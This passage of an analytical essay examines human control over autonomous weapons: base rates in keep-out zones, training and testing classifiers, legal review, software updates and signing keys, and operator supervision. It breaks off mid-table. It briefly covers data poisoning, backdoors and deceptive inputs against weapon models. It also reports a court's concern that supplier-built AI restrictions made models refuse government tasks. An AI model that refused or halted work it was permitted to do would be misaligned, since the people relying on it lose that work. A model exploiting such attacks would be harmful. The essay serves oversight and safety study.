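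East Germany's former border commander defended its mines much as others defend autonomous sentries, arguing that the mines lay in marked military zones behind high fences and that people knew the danger. The court rejected similar arguments from other East German officials, objecting to the mines' automatic and indiscriminate effect and to orders to protect the border at all costs. The judgment is a less direct guide to a fence around an ammunition depot, because the border existed largely to stop people leaving the country, and that counted heavily against it.

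### The French view of keep-out zones

The Defence Ethics Committee is more open to the idea. It suggests that using a PALWS to neutralise a vehicle that has entered a keep-out zone, such as a demilitarised, no-fly or no-sail zone, could be considered legitimate even if people might be aboard, provided there are sufficient guarantees against collateral damage. The committee offers this as an example of how moral acceptability varies with the situation, not as a general permission.

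The condition also fails to protect civilians whom the weapon treats as targets, because collateral damage normally means harm to people and things other than the target. If a family takes a wrong turn into the zone and the weapon targets their car, the guarantee does not cover them. A commander would therefore need good grounds for believing that the vehicle itself was hostile, or a way to neutralise it without killing anyone inside.

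### How the choice of hours changes the errors

The strength of those grounds depends partly on who else uses the zone. In an invented example, a commander protects a naval base with a weapon that watches the water in front of it. Every day 400 boats enter the zone, 2 of them hostile. The weapon's classifier, the software that sorts boats into hostile and harmless, flags 95% of the hostile boats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

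On an average day it flags 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 hostile boats and 0.01 × 398 = 4.0 other boats, so about two thirds of the boats it flags are not hostile. Harmless boats are so much more common that even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than there are attackers.

Now suppose the commander closes the zone at night, gives notice, and allows the weapon to operate only then. Both hostile boats still enter, along with twenty others.

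| Arrangement | Other boats entering | Hostile boats flagged | Other boats flagged | Share of flagged boats that are not hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zone open, 1% of other boats flagged | 398 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Zone open, 0.5% of other boats flagged | 398 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Closed at night, 1% of other boats flagged | 20 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 10% |

Halving the classifier's false-alarm rate helps much less than the closure does. Engineers would have to cut the rate from 1% to about 0.05% to match the closure without reducing traffic. Catching every hostile boat would barely change the result, since about two thirds of the flagged boats would still be harmless. The zone and hours the commander chooses can therefore matter more than the classifier's accuracy, and the commander can change them without waiting for new software.

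The closure still doesn't justify letting the weapon fire at every boat it flags, because 0.2 harmless boats a night adds up to more than 70 a year. The calculation also assumes that the 20 boats look like ordinary traffic. Boats that enter despite a closure may have broken radios, no lights or crews who are lost, which might make a classifier treat them as hostile. If it flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, about half of all flagged boats would again be harmless. The weapon also protects the base only during closed hours, so patrol boats or human gunners have to cover the day.

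### Keeping the task under command

The calculation holds only while the closure works, and the commander has to keep it working. The people who use the water must receive notice in their own languages, early enough to change their plans, and must be able to obey it. Brehm reported in 2017 that the areas along the Gaza border fence that Palestinians entered at their peril covered about 35% of the territory's farmland and had no clear markings or fence on the Gaza side. Under such conditions, entry is very weak evidence of hostility, because people may not know where the zone begins and may have crops inside it.

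Warnings give those who missed the notice a second chance. For the naval base, the commander could set an outer strip where the weapon may only warn, wide enough for a slow boat to turn round before it reaches the area where the weapon may use force. A skipper may not hear a loudspeaker over an engine, so lights and radio calls should go with it. Someone also has to watch how the boat responds, since one that keeps coming may have lost its steering.

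Permission to use force should expire at dawn unless an officer renews it. Before each renewal, the officer should see how many boats entered the zone the night before, how many the weapon flagged, and what the flagged ones turned out to be. Without this information, the officer could easily end up signing out of routine. Brehm argues that people must keep constant, or at least frequent and periodic, control over every individual attack. Nightly renewal alone would probably not meet that standard, so an operator should still look at each flagged boat before the weapon fires.

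Civilian traffic can also change between renewals. A storm may drive fishing boats towards the harbour, or fighting along the coast may send families out to sea. If 200 civilian boats entered on a closed night, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 2 of them, as many as the hostile boats it catches. The commander can prepare for this by setting a stopping condition. For example, once more than 40 boats have entered, the weapon may only observe and warn until an officer has found out why. A count is a practical trigger because sensors can count boats much more reliably than they can tell which ones are hostile.

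## Supervising training and testing before a weapon enters service

The naval base example assumed that the weapon wrongly flags 1% of harmless boats as hostile. In practice, a commander has to get that figure from the people who built and tested the weapon. The figure depends on which images they used, what they counted as a hostile boat and where they ran the tests. They usually make these choices long before any mission, but an officer with no engineering training can understand and question most of them.

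### How a model learns to recognise targets

Some weapons classify objects by rules that a programmer wrote, such as the speed and course checks on the Phalanx, while others use a model trained on examples. In supervised learning, the most established training method, developers collect thousands of sensor images, and annotators label each one, for example as "armoured vehicle" or "other". The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. For each image, it produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image shows an armoured vehicle.

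At first the scores are no better than guesses. The training software compares each score with the label and calculates an error measure, the loss. For a score *p*, a common choice is −ln(*p*) if the image shows an armoured vehicle and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A score of 0.9 for a real armoured vehicle then adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. The software works out how to change each value slightly so that the average loss falls, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times with other images.

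No one ever writes down what a tank looks like, so the model relies on whatever patterns reduced the loss on its training data. If most of the tanks stood on snow and most of the lorries on tarmac, it may respond partly to the snow. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) warns that testing may not reveal such biases, because the testers don't know about them either.

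### Military choices in the training data

Annotators need instructions, and writing them involves military and legal decisions. If the loitering munitions over the supply route are to attack armoured vehicles, someone has to decide whether to label an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out tank or an armoured bulldozer as a target.

The choice of civilian objects in the training data matters just as much. A model is unlikely to learn to tell a tank from a combine harvester if the data contains no harvesters. Officers who know the region can list the civilian vehicles that use its roads, which developers working in another country probably can't do.

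Somebody also has to weigh missed targets against false alarms. Developers can do this by giving false alarms more weight in the loss, or by setting a higher threshold, the score above which the weapon treats an object as a target. If a false alarm does harm *F* and a missed target does harm *M*, flagging an object is worthwhile only when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). Treating a false alarm as 99 times worse than a miss gives a threshold of 0.99. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. (The formula works only if the scores are honest probabilities, which testers have to check.)

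The table shows how the choice might affect the results of an invented test with 1,000 armoured vehicles and 10,000 others. Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

| Threshold | Armoured vehicles found | Other vehicles flagged | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 950 | 200 | 95% | 83% |
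| 0.9 | 850 | 30 | 85% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 700 | 4 | 70% | 99% |

A commander should be suspicious of a single figure for accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. In this test, a model that never flagged anything would be 91% accurate. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of traffic, as at the naval base. At the middle threshold, precision would fall from 97% to 59% if there were 200 other vehicles for every armoured one instead of 10.

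### What a commander can check

Inspecting the model's internal values would tell a commander almost nothing. These questions are more useful:

- **Specification.** What should the weapon recognise, what must it never attack, and how many missed targets will the force accept to avoid one false alarm?
- **Origin of the data.** Where and when did sensors record the images, how many are synthetic, and who labelled them?
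- **Test conditions.** In what weather, terrain and traffic did the testers try the weapon, and did anyone try to deceive it?
- **Known failures.** What has it mistaken for a target, and has the developer found out why?
- **Forbidden conditions.** Where and when must nobody use it?

The last answer should go straight into the mission limits. If nobody has tested the weapon in snow, the order should forbid its use in snow.

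France has moved towards giving commanders this information. In the Ministry of the Armed Forces' January 2025 *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the Defence Ethics Committee went further than its 2021 guidelines. The committee recommends tying every AI system to clearly defined use cases for which people have tested, verified and approved it. Where commanders need very reliable results, it wants the armed forces to control the training and test data and match them as closely as possible to the military use, and it accepts that this will cost money.

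The committee also asks for transparency documents that would cover a system's purpose and methods, its training and test data, who was responsible for its design, and the likely consequences of using it. The documents are partly meant to answer questions from commanders and operators, and the committee wants military training to teach people how to understand them. But a right to read documents gives people less influence than a say in what the developers build. The committee also includes annotators among the people whose responsibilities must be clear, which is sensible because so much depends on the labels.

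That say is difficult to arrange because the officer who takes the weapon into battle may have been a cadet when the developers chose the images. Someone from the force that will use the weapon therefore has to represent future commanders during development. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, has made a related recommendation for Pentagon acquisition in general, that end users should give continuing input and testers should help shape acquisition strategies.

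One reasonable division of the work is this:

| Role | Work before the weapon enters service | What this person cannot settle alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commander, or an officer representing future users | Defines targets, protected objects and acceptable errors | Whether the model meets the specification |
| Developer | Collects data, directs annotators, trains the model, records its limits | How to weigh a missed target against a false alarm |
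| Tester | Keeps separate data, tries to make the weapon fail, reports results for each condition | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Lawyer | Judges whether the intended use is lawful and attaches conditions | Whether the test results are sound |

### Testing with data the developers have not seen

The most detailed US rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers live-fire testing and operational testing (tests under realistic conditions of use). It distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the training set and use the validation set to track its progress and adjust training. Developers and testers share a test set for measuring the finished model, and testers withhold an independent test set from the developers.

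The independent test set must not share any items with the other sets. It should resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include kinds of examples missing from the training data. Secrecy matters because developers who can see a score tend to keep whichever version scores best. After enough attempts, they may have a model that suits the test images particularly well but does worse on everything else.

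The manual also gives two reasons why a good test result may not apply to the model in the weapon. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. A model may also need compressing to fit the computer on a small drone, which can change its behaviour. A commander should therefore ask whether the version in the weapon is the one that was tested. The model card, a short document giving a model's intended uses, limits and test results, should answer this. A data card does the same for a dataset.

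Testers need more than the images. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a testing journal, points out that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because separate organisations build and test the systems. To address this, the manual requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers can then inspect the developers' work without revealing the independent test to them.

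Good scores on images are only part of the evidence. CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A model might do well on sharp photographs and badly on video from a drone turning hard in the wind. The manual therefore requires testing the model together with the rest of the weapon and its human users.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning. Its main gap is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, often in simulation. If a drone recognised vehicles with a supervised model but had learned how to approach them by reinforcement learning, the manual would cover only the recognition. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded methods matured. In July 2026 the official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, published under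 the department's new name, the Department of War, still showed no change. The manual also assigns no specific task to the officer who will order the weapon's use.

### The safety precepts on machine learning

Testing a model makes sense only if the model stays the same afterwards. The Department of Defense's precepts guide states that a model's validation no longer holds if the model learns afterwards. Its solution is "managed machine learning", which requires a design that lets people switch learning on and off without disturbing validated behaviour.

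Two of its precepts follow from this. The first is that operators should be able to disable learning mode, the setting in which a machine changes its own knowledge or decision logic. The second is that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. With learning disabled, the machine may still collect data and store new decision logic for engineers to study, but it may not act on that logic. Learning has to be on during training, so the guide suggests replacing the weapons with harmless equivalents. It also points out that if one of several identical machines kept learning in the field, it could come to differ from the others, and their test results would no longer apply to it.

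A further precept allows the weapon to select and engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. This supports treating the target definition as a command decision, and it rules out a model inferring new kinds of target.

The guide proposes two safeguards in case the model is still wrong. Engineers can set confidence boundaries, so that the system rejects uncertain predictions and refers the decision to a human. If the weapon has lost its radio link, no human can answer, so the sensible default is to hold fire. Engineers can also add a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or conventional software reviews what the autonomous function plans to do. For example, software can check whether an attack lies inside the permitted area. This check can't confirm that the object on the road is a tank, but testers can verify it much more thoroughly than a learned model because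 it always gives the same answer for the same input.

All of these precepts are recommendations. A programme may depart from them if it documents its engineering reasons. The official who accepts the risk should then review the decision and make sure the commander also hears about it.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose testers show a weapon 300 harmless boats and it flags none of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

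(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 trials without an error, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

These are weak claims for a weapon that meets a lot of civilian traffic. At 400 harmless boats a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean a false alarm every two or three days. Supporting a claim of at most one a year would take about 438,000 error-free trials. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers then retrain the model to remove the error, the count restarts from zero because the retrained model is a different one.

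The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames from ten flights show the same few boats in the same light, and they may be worth little more than ten trials. And the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the 3,000 clean trials divide up like this:

| Condition | Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear daylight | 2,700 | 0.1% |
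| Rain | 240 | 1.2% |
| Snow | 60 | 5% |
| Smoke at night | 0 | None |

The overall figure of 0.1% is correct for a force that meets snow one time in fifty. A commander planning a winter operation needs the 5% figure, and the test gives no figure for one planning to attack at night through smoke. Simulation can supply many more trials cheaply, but the bound then describes performance in the simulator, and somebody has to check how well the simulator matches the real world.

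In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, used an example that shows how far results can shift. Researchers used a 3D simulator to show a deep-learning model a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in normal positions and then in unusual ones, where it misidentified them. Cummings remarks that a bus on its side is rare in everyday driving but such sights are typical of a battlefield. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2019, and a current model may well identify the bus. But the bound for a new model still doesn't cover any position, damage or camouflage that its testers left out.

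Deception is harder to deal with, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) notes that tests with deceptive inputs have led learned systems into serious mistakes that a human would easily have avoided. A random sample of ordinary traffic contains hardly any such inputs, so the 3/*n* rule cannot bound the error rate under attack. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testing to include evasion (deliberately fooling the system) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from). An enemy may still find a weakness that the testers missed.

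### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also calls for legal reviews.

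The words "some or all" allow a lawyer to approve a weapon for one use and reject it for another. A munition that recognises armoured vehicles reliably might be lawful over open desert and unlawful in a town where engineers are using armoured bulldozers to clear rubble. In its 2025 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee similarly argues that AI is not a weapon in itself, so lawyers have to examine the system that contains it and the way a force will use it. The Committee calls for a full review whenever the armed forces develop AI or build it into a system, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. France also repeats reviews when later changes could undermine the original legal opinion.

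Such a review depends heavily on the tests. To judge whether a weapon can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, a lawyer needs its error rates for the places where the force means to use it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also wants reviewers to know, before a weapon enters service, what evidence its software needs before each kind of action. That evidence might be a reliable position fix or a consistent target identification. The proposal seems right, since those conditions are part of what the lawyer is approving and should not be discovered only after an accident.

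The reviewer still can't decide whether a particular attack will be proportionate, so that judgment remains with the commander.

### Certification in place of control

Cummings argues that governments should demand "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. Certification would have two layers: a senior human would decide whether and under what conditions a target is legitimate, and objective, rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. Manufacturers and the armed forces would bear the burden of proof, and manufacturers would lose their US legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

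Cummings bases her case on how badly people perform under pressure. In 1994, American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings doubts that a stressed pilot with a few seconds to decide exercises meaningful control, and she thinks commanders would be obliged to use a machine that could be shown to do better. She believes the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets that standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings.

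Cummings's other example supports the proposal less well. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had used faulty maps and their review failed to catch the mistake. The weapon hit the coordinates it was given, so certifying its guidance would not have prevented the bombing. Cummings acknowledges that the error was human, but replies that the line of accountability was at least clear.

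She also admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test learned systems well enough to certify them for moving targets. If human crews misidentify one harmless vehicle in 1,000, the 3/*n* rule means testers would need 3,000 trials without an error to support the claim that the machine is no worse. They would need that many for every important condition. Even a machine with a lower average error rate may have a fault that repeats in every weapon carrying the model.

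Boulanin and colleagues raise the most serious objection to relying on advance limits, which is that nobody knows the exact circumstances of an attack beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini object similarly to a Dutch proposal to exercise control at the planning stage. They think this may be enough for known, mapped targets but not for a munition that loiters while conditions change. By default, they would have a human choose each target, with internationally agreed exceptions, such as a supervisor with a veto for defences against incoming rockets. Automation bias weakens that remedy, because supervisors may accept the machine's recommendations without questioning them.

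Cummings is right that a human who cannot follow events adds little safety, and her standard of proof would improve any weapon. But that standard can replace human control only where the target and its surroundings are unlikely to change between approval and impact. On the supply route, a weapon might be certified to attack armoured vehicles on open ground in clear daylight. If a column of refugees came down the road beside a tank, the weapon would still be operating within its certificate, and someone would have to stop the attack.

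## Controlling updates and learning after a weapon enters service

A certificate that allows a weapon to attack armoured vehicles in clear daylight covers only the software and conditions that testers examined. Both can change soon after the weapon reaches the front. Engineers release new versions of the software, the enemy changes its camouflage, and some weapons can alter their own software during a mission. A commander who read the test report three months ago may therefore be launching a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in the tests.

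### Three kinds of change

In offline learning, engineers retrain the model between missions on data that people have chosen, then install the new version. In online learning, the machine changes its own model during the mission. A weapon can also behave differently with the same software because its surroundings have changed. A model that separates tanks from lorries well in spring may do worse in August, when combine harvesters appear on the roads.

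| Change | What the commander can approve | What the commander can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline update between missions | The new version, before anyone uses it | Differences between the old and new versions in the same tests |
| Online learning during a mission | Limits on what may change, set before launch | Very little until the weapon returns, unless it reports each change over a working link |
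| New surroundings, same software | Only whether to go on using the weapon | Unusual counts, and targets that other sensors saw but the weapon missed |

A change in surroundings is easy to overlook because no version number changes and nobody asks the commander for approval. Suppose the loitering munitions over the supply route normally flag about 12 armoured vehicles a night, and one night they flag only 3. If vehicles arrive independently of each other, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer is e⁻¹² × (1 + 12 + 72 + 288), or about 0.2%. Real convoys arrive in clusters, so their numbers vary more than this, but the drop is still a good reason to check the recorded video. The commander can't tell from the count alone whether fewer vehicles are using the road or the software is failing to recognise them.

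### Why the French committee wants learning kept offline

The Defence Ethics Committee warns that a weapon that learns during a mission, without proper control over what it learns, could behave in unexpected ways outside its intended framework. The Committee prefers offline learning because people keep control of the data.

Annotators label training data offline, but none are available during a mission, so a machine that learns then may have to use its own predictions as labels. Suppose a munition treats any vehicle travelling with recognised tanks as another example of a tank. If an ambulance follows the column, the model becomes more likely to classify ambulances as tanks, and the munition may then attack an ambulance that is driving alone.

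An enemy could cause such mistakes on purpose. The committee lists poisoned training data and hidden backdoors among the known attacks on machine learning. Offline retraining is vulnerable too, because many of the new images come from places the enemy controls, but engineers have time to check the images for staged scenes before they install the update.

Guideline G9 allows for exceptions under clear conditions, but it doesn't specify the conditions or who should write them. Sensible conditions would list the functions that may learn and limit how far they may change. They would also require the weapon to record each change and return to the tested version after the mission. A drone could then learn which radio frequencies the enemy is jamming while its target profile stayed fixed.

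Online learning in target recognition is much harder to justify, because nobody could test the result before the weapon acted on it. Regular field inspections would help only a little, since an inspector can examine what the weapon has learned so far, but it may learn something else before the next inspection.

The committee also worries about improvements that work as intended. New abilities could create a mismatch between what a weapon can do, how command means to use it and what the forces have trained for. Suppose an update lets loitering munitions divide targets among themselves. An operator who trained on the old version sees one turn away from a tank, assumes a fault and aborts a valid attack. Once told of the feature, the same operator might see a munition heading for a farm and wrongly assume that it is leaving its target to another. Tests of the software alone would miss both mistakes,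 so the commander should keep the feature switched off until crews have practised with it.

### Tyres on tanks

Offline learning is safer but slower, and an enemy can exploit the delay. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (McKee and Colclough, 2025), a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the opposing force's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. That force wants new software, possibly within hours.

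The tyres might change a tank's outline and heat pattern enough to lower its score from 0.95 to 0.6. If the threshold is 0.9, the munition flies past. Missing the tank is a military problem that doesn't endanger civilians, but a hasty fix could endanger them.

The quickest fix is to lower the threshold, which means changing one number. In the invented test of 10,000 other vehicles described earlier, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 raised false alarms from 30 to 200.

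Retraining the model on pictures of tyre-covered tanks takes longer and can introduce a less obvious fault. This table extends the invented test:

| Test group | Number in group | Flagged by old version | Flagged by retrained version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary armoured vehicles | 1,000 | 850 | 845 |
| Armoured vehicles covered in tyres | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Other vehicles, no load of tyres | 9,940 | 30 | 15 |
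| Lorries and trailers carrying tyres | 60 | 0 | 18 |

The retrained version finds four times as many disguised tanks, and total false alarms rise only from 30 to 33. But it has learned to associate tyres with tanks, and now flags 30% of the civilian vehicles that carry tyres. An officer who saw only the totals would probably approve the new version.

McKee and Colclough point to Ukraine, where each side's battlefield innovations quickly prompt new ones from the other. They say this pace strains US policy on weapons reviews, and that the symposium's scenario is becoming more realistic as both sides work towards autonomous weapons. They don't measure how long a Ukrainian or Russian unit takes to update its recognition software. The figure of "hours" describes what a force in this position would need and is weak evidence of what any force has achieved.

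### When a change needs a new legal review

US rules differ on which modifications need legal review. According to the Lieber Institute post, a Pentagon directive requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Under Army policy, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if their changes substantially alter a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. The Army's test is more practical, because a strict reading of the directive could require legal review of every map correction.

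The retrained model is still intended to attack tanks. Its effects have changed, but only someone who checked its results on vehicles carrying tyres would know. Lowering the threshold is a far smaller edit than retraining, but it causes many more false alarms. Whether an update needs a review should therefore depend on how it changes the weapon's behaviour in tests, whatever the size of the edit.

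France's rule on repeat reviews, as the Defence Ethics Committee quotes it, covers obsolescence and innovation only where they change a weapon's functions. "Obsolescence" might include a model that no longer works against the enemy's camouflage. But a lawyer could reply that an enemy disguising its tanks with tyres does not change any function of the weapon.

A workable rule would require a new review before use if a change does any of the following:

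- adds a type of target or a new way of attacking;
- extends use to surroundings that the earlier review did not cover;
- increases errors against any group of civilians or protected objects;
- weakens a safeguard, or permits learning during a mission.

When a weapon's surroundings change but its software doesn't, there may be no modification to submit for review. The commander should still stop using the weapon in the affected conditions and ask for new tests, because the duty of precaution applies whether or not a review is due.

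A single office, the National Security Law Division, normally reviews the US Army's weapons. McKee and Colclough call this arrangement a single point of failure that cannot keep up with innovation at the front, and they suggest three remedies. Legal advisers in the units could carry out preliminary reviews, and higher levels would give final approval as the weapon matures. Headquarters could delegate some categories of review to commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war. Or the central office could set up a fast-track board that uses AI to help screen and prioritise cases.

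Unit lawyers can respond quickly and know the local situation, but they work beside the commander who wants the fix, and few of them could judge whether a test was sound. A fast-track board would have more expertise, but every urgent request would still pass through one office. Delegation looks most promising, especially if headquarters reviews the base system and the theatre reviews modifications to it.

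Headquarters could add limits agreed in advance, for example by letting the theatre approve retraining for the same type of target if false alarms do not rise for any civilian group. The tyre fix would fail that condition and go to headquarters, while a correction that met it could go ahead the same day. Reviewers should compare each new version with the one that headquarters originally approved. If they compared it only with the previous version and tolerated a 10% rise in false alarms each time, ten updates could multiply the rate by 2.6.

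The review should also produce instructions for use. Buchan (2026), an article in a US law journal, argues that legal reviews can help commanders understand how to use technologies such as AI lawfully. A lawyer might approve the tyre fix for a stretch of desert but forbid it on roads where farmers and scrap dealers drive.

### An update procedure

The tyre fix could go through the following procedure, which combines ordinary software practice with military approval.

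Engineers begin with a version record, which lists the training data, the threshold, the test results and the people who approved the version. It also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the software file. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly produce a different hash, so operators can check before launch that the weapon contains the approved version. After an accident, investigators can use the record to identify which software version caused it.

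Testers then run regression tests, which check whether a change has damaged something that used to work. They run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and report the results separately for each group, as in the table above. A computer can replay stored images quickly, but good images of the new camouflage are harder to find because the enemy has only just started using it. Forty independent pictures of tyre-covered tanks would support only a rough estimate of the share of such tanks the new version finds.

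Frequent updates also give faulty versions more chances to pass by luck. If each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing the tests and engineers submit 20 of them over several months, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testers therefore need to keep adding cases that the developers have not seen.

The next step is a staged release, in which a few munitions carry both versions. Only the old version can trigger an attack, while the new one records what it would have done. If their results differ for 25 of the 2,000 vehicles they observe, an analyst can look at all 25 before the new version controls a weapon. This step is difficult to shorten because the munitions have to observe enough vehicles. In the meantime, the force can keep using the old version and have people select the disguised tanks themselves.

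Rollback means going back to the previous version if the new one fails. Engineers have to keep the old version available and check that it still works with the current maps and radios. The commander also has to reconsider the mission limits, because the old version can't recognize disguised tanks.

Finally, operators receive a notice that explains what has changed and which mistakes the new version tends to make. It should warn, for example, that the weapon may mistake a trailer full of tyres for a tank, rather than just list "improved recognition of armoured vehicles". The commander then approves the new version for particular missions. Permission to use the old version should not carry over automatically.

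### Who holds the power to update

This procedure controls updates only if nobody can bypass it. A weapon can be built to accept only software with a digital signature, a code that proves who approved the software. Whoever holds the secret key for making signatures can then decide what the weapon will accept. If only the manufacturer has a key, the armed forces depend on its goodwill and security. Requiring signatures from both the manufacturer and the armed forces would prevent either from installing an update alone, but it would also let either block an urgent repair.

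The Defence Ethics Committee addresses this dependence in guideline G19, where it asks France to retain national control over the technology in a PALWS's critical functions and software, including design, production and maintenance. The committee considers this vital to the country's strategic autonomy. It also warns that project managers, contracting authorities and operators may lose expertise in such complicated systems, and with it control over them.

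A signing key is therefore only part of national control. If a foreign company holds the training data and employs everyone who understands the model, France could refuse a bad update but couldn't develop a replacement itself. To do that, it would need its own engineers, computers and data, and its model might still be less accurate than one it could buy abroad. The committee accepts cooperation with partners, so G19 does not require France to build everything alone. At a minimum, France would need to be able to test, repair and keep using the critical software if a supplier withdrew.

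### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also influence a system through its contract and restrictions built into the software. Both became issues in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

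The Pentagon responded in early 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. It also cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

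Anthropic won the first case in August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judge found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

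On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that continued use of Claude in the department's information systems posed a security risk covered by the law. It noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. Reuters quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

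The Pentagon's supporters argue that a commander must be able to rely on equipment for any lawful mission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The government also feared future changes. At a May hearing, its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

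Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic also argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Much of the legal argument is about the definition of a supply chain risk, which includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions but also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority and the dissenting judge disagreed about whether Anthropic met this definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress had other threats in mind.

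On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, given its record in three earlier major cases. The September ruling stands until the court grants the request.

The case concerns general-purpose models in information systems, so it is only an indirect guide to the recognition software in a munition. Still, commanders have good reason to share the majority's concern about reliability. A force can plan around a restriction it knows about, or buy from another supplier, but an unexpected refusal during an attack could be as damaging as a broken sensor. This concern applies to every supplier, and blacklisting one does not make another's model more predictable. Anthropic's warning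 also matters, because a force that rejects a supplier's judgement about reliability needs its own test results to show that the model is reliable enough.

National control would solve only part of this problem. If the armed forces kept their own copy of a model and the only signing key, the supplier could no longer change that copy during a war. But any restrictions the supplier had already trained into it would remain, and testers would have to look for them before the weapon entered service.

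## Whether human supervisors notice errors in time

Testers will not find every fault before a weapon enters service, so some will first appear during a mission. Suppose an operator is watching the loitering munitions over the supply route when one begins to attack a tank with refugees walking beside it. The operator has the authority to stop the attack and a button that does it, but these help only if the operator notices the refugees and realises in time what the munition is about to do.

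### Five steps from sensor to decision

Several things have to go right before anyone presses the button.

| Step | On the supply route | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon reports its state | The munition sends video, its classification and its current mode | The display shows only the label "tank", without the people around it |
| The operator attends | The operator looks at this munition's video | Nothing has happened for hours, or four other munitions are also sending alerts |
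| The operator understands | The operator knows that the munition will attack without approval | The operator thinks it is waiting for approval |
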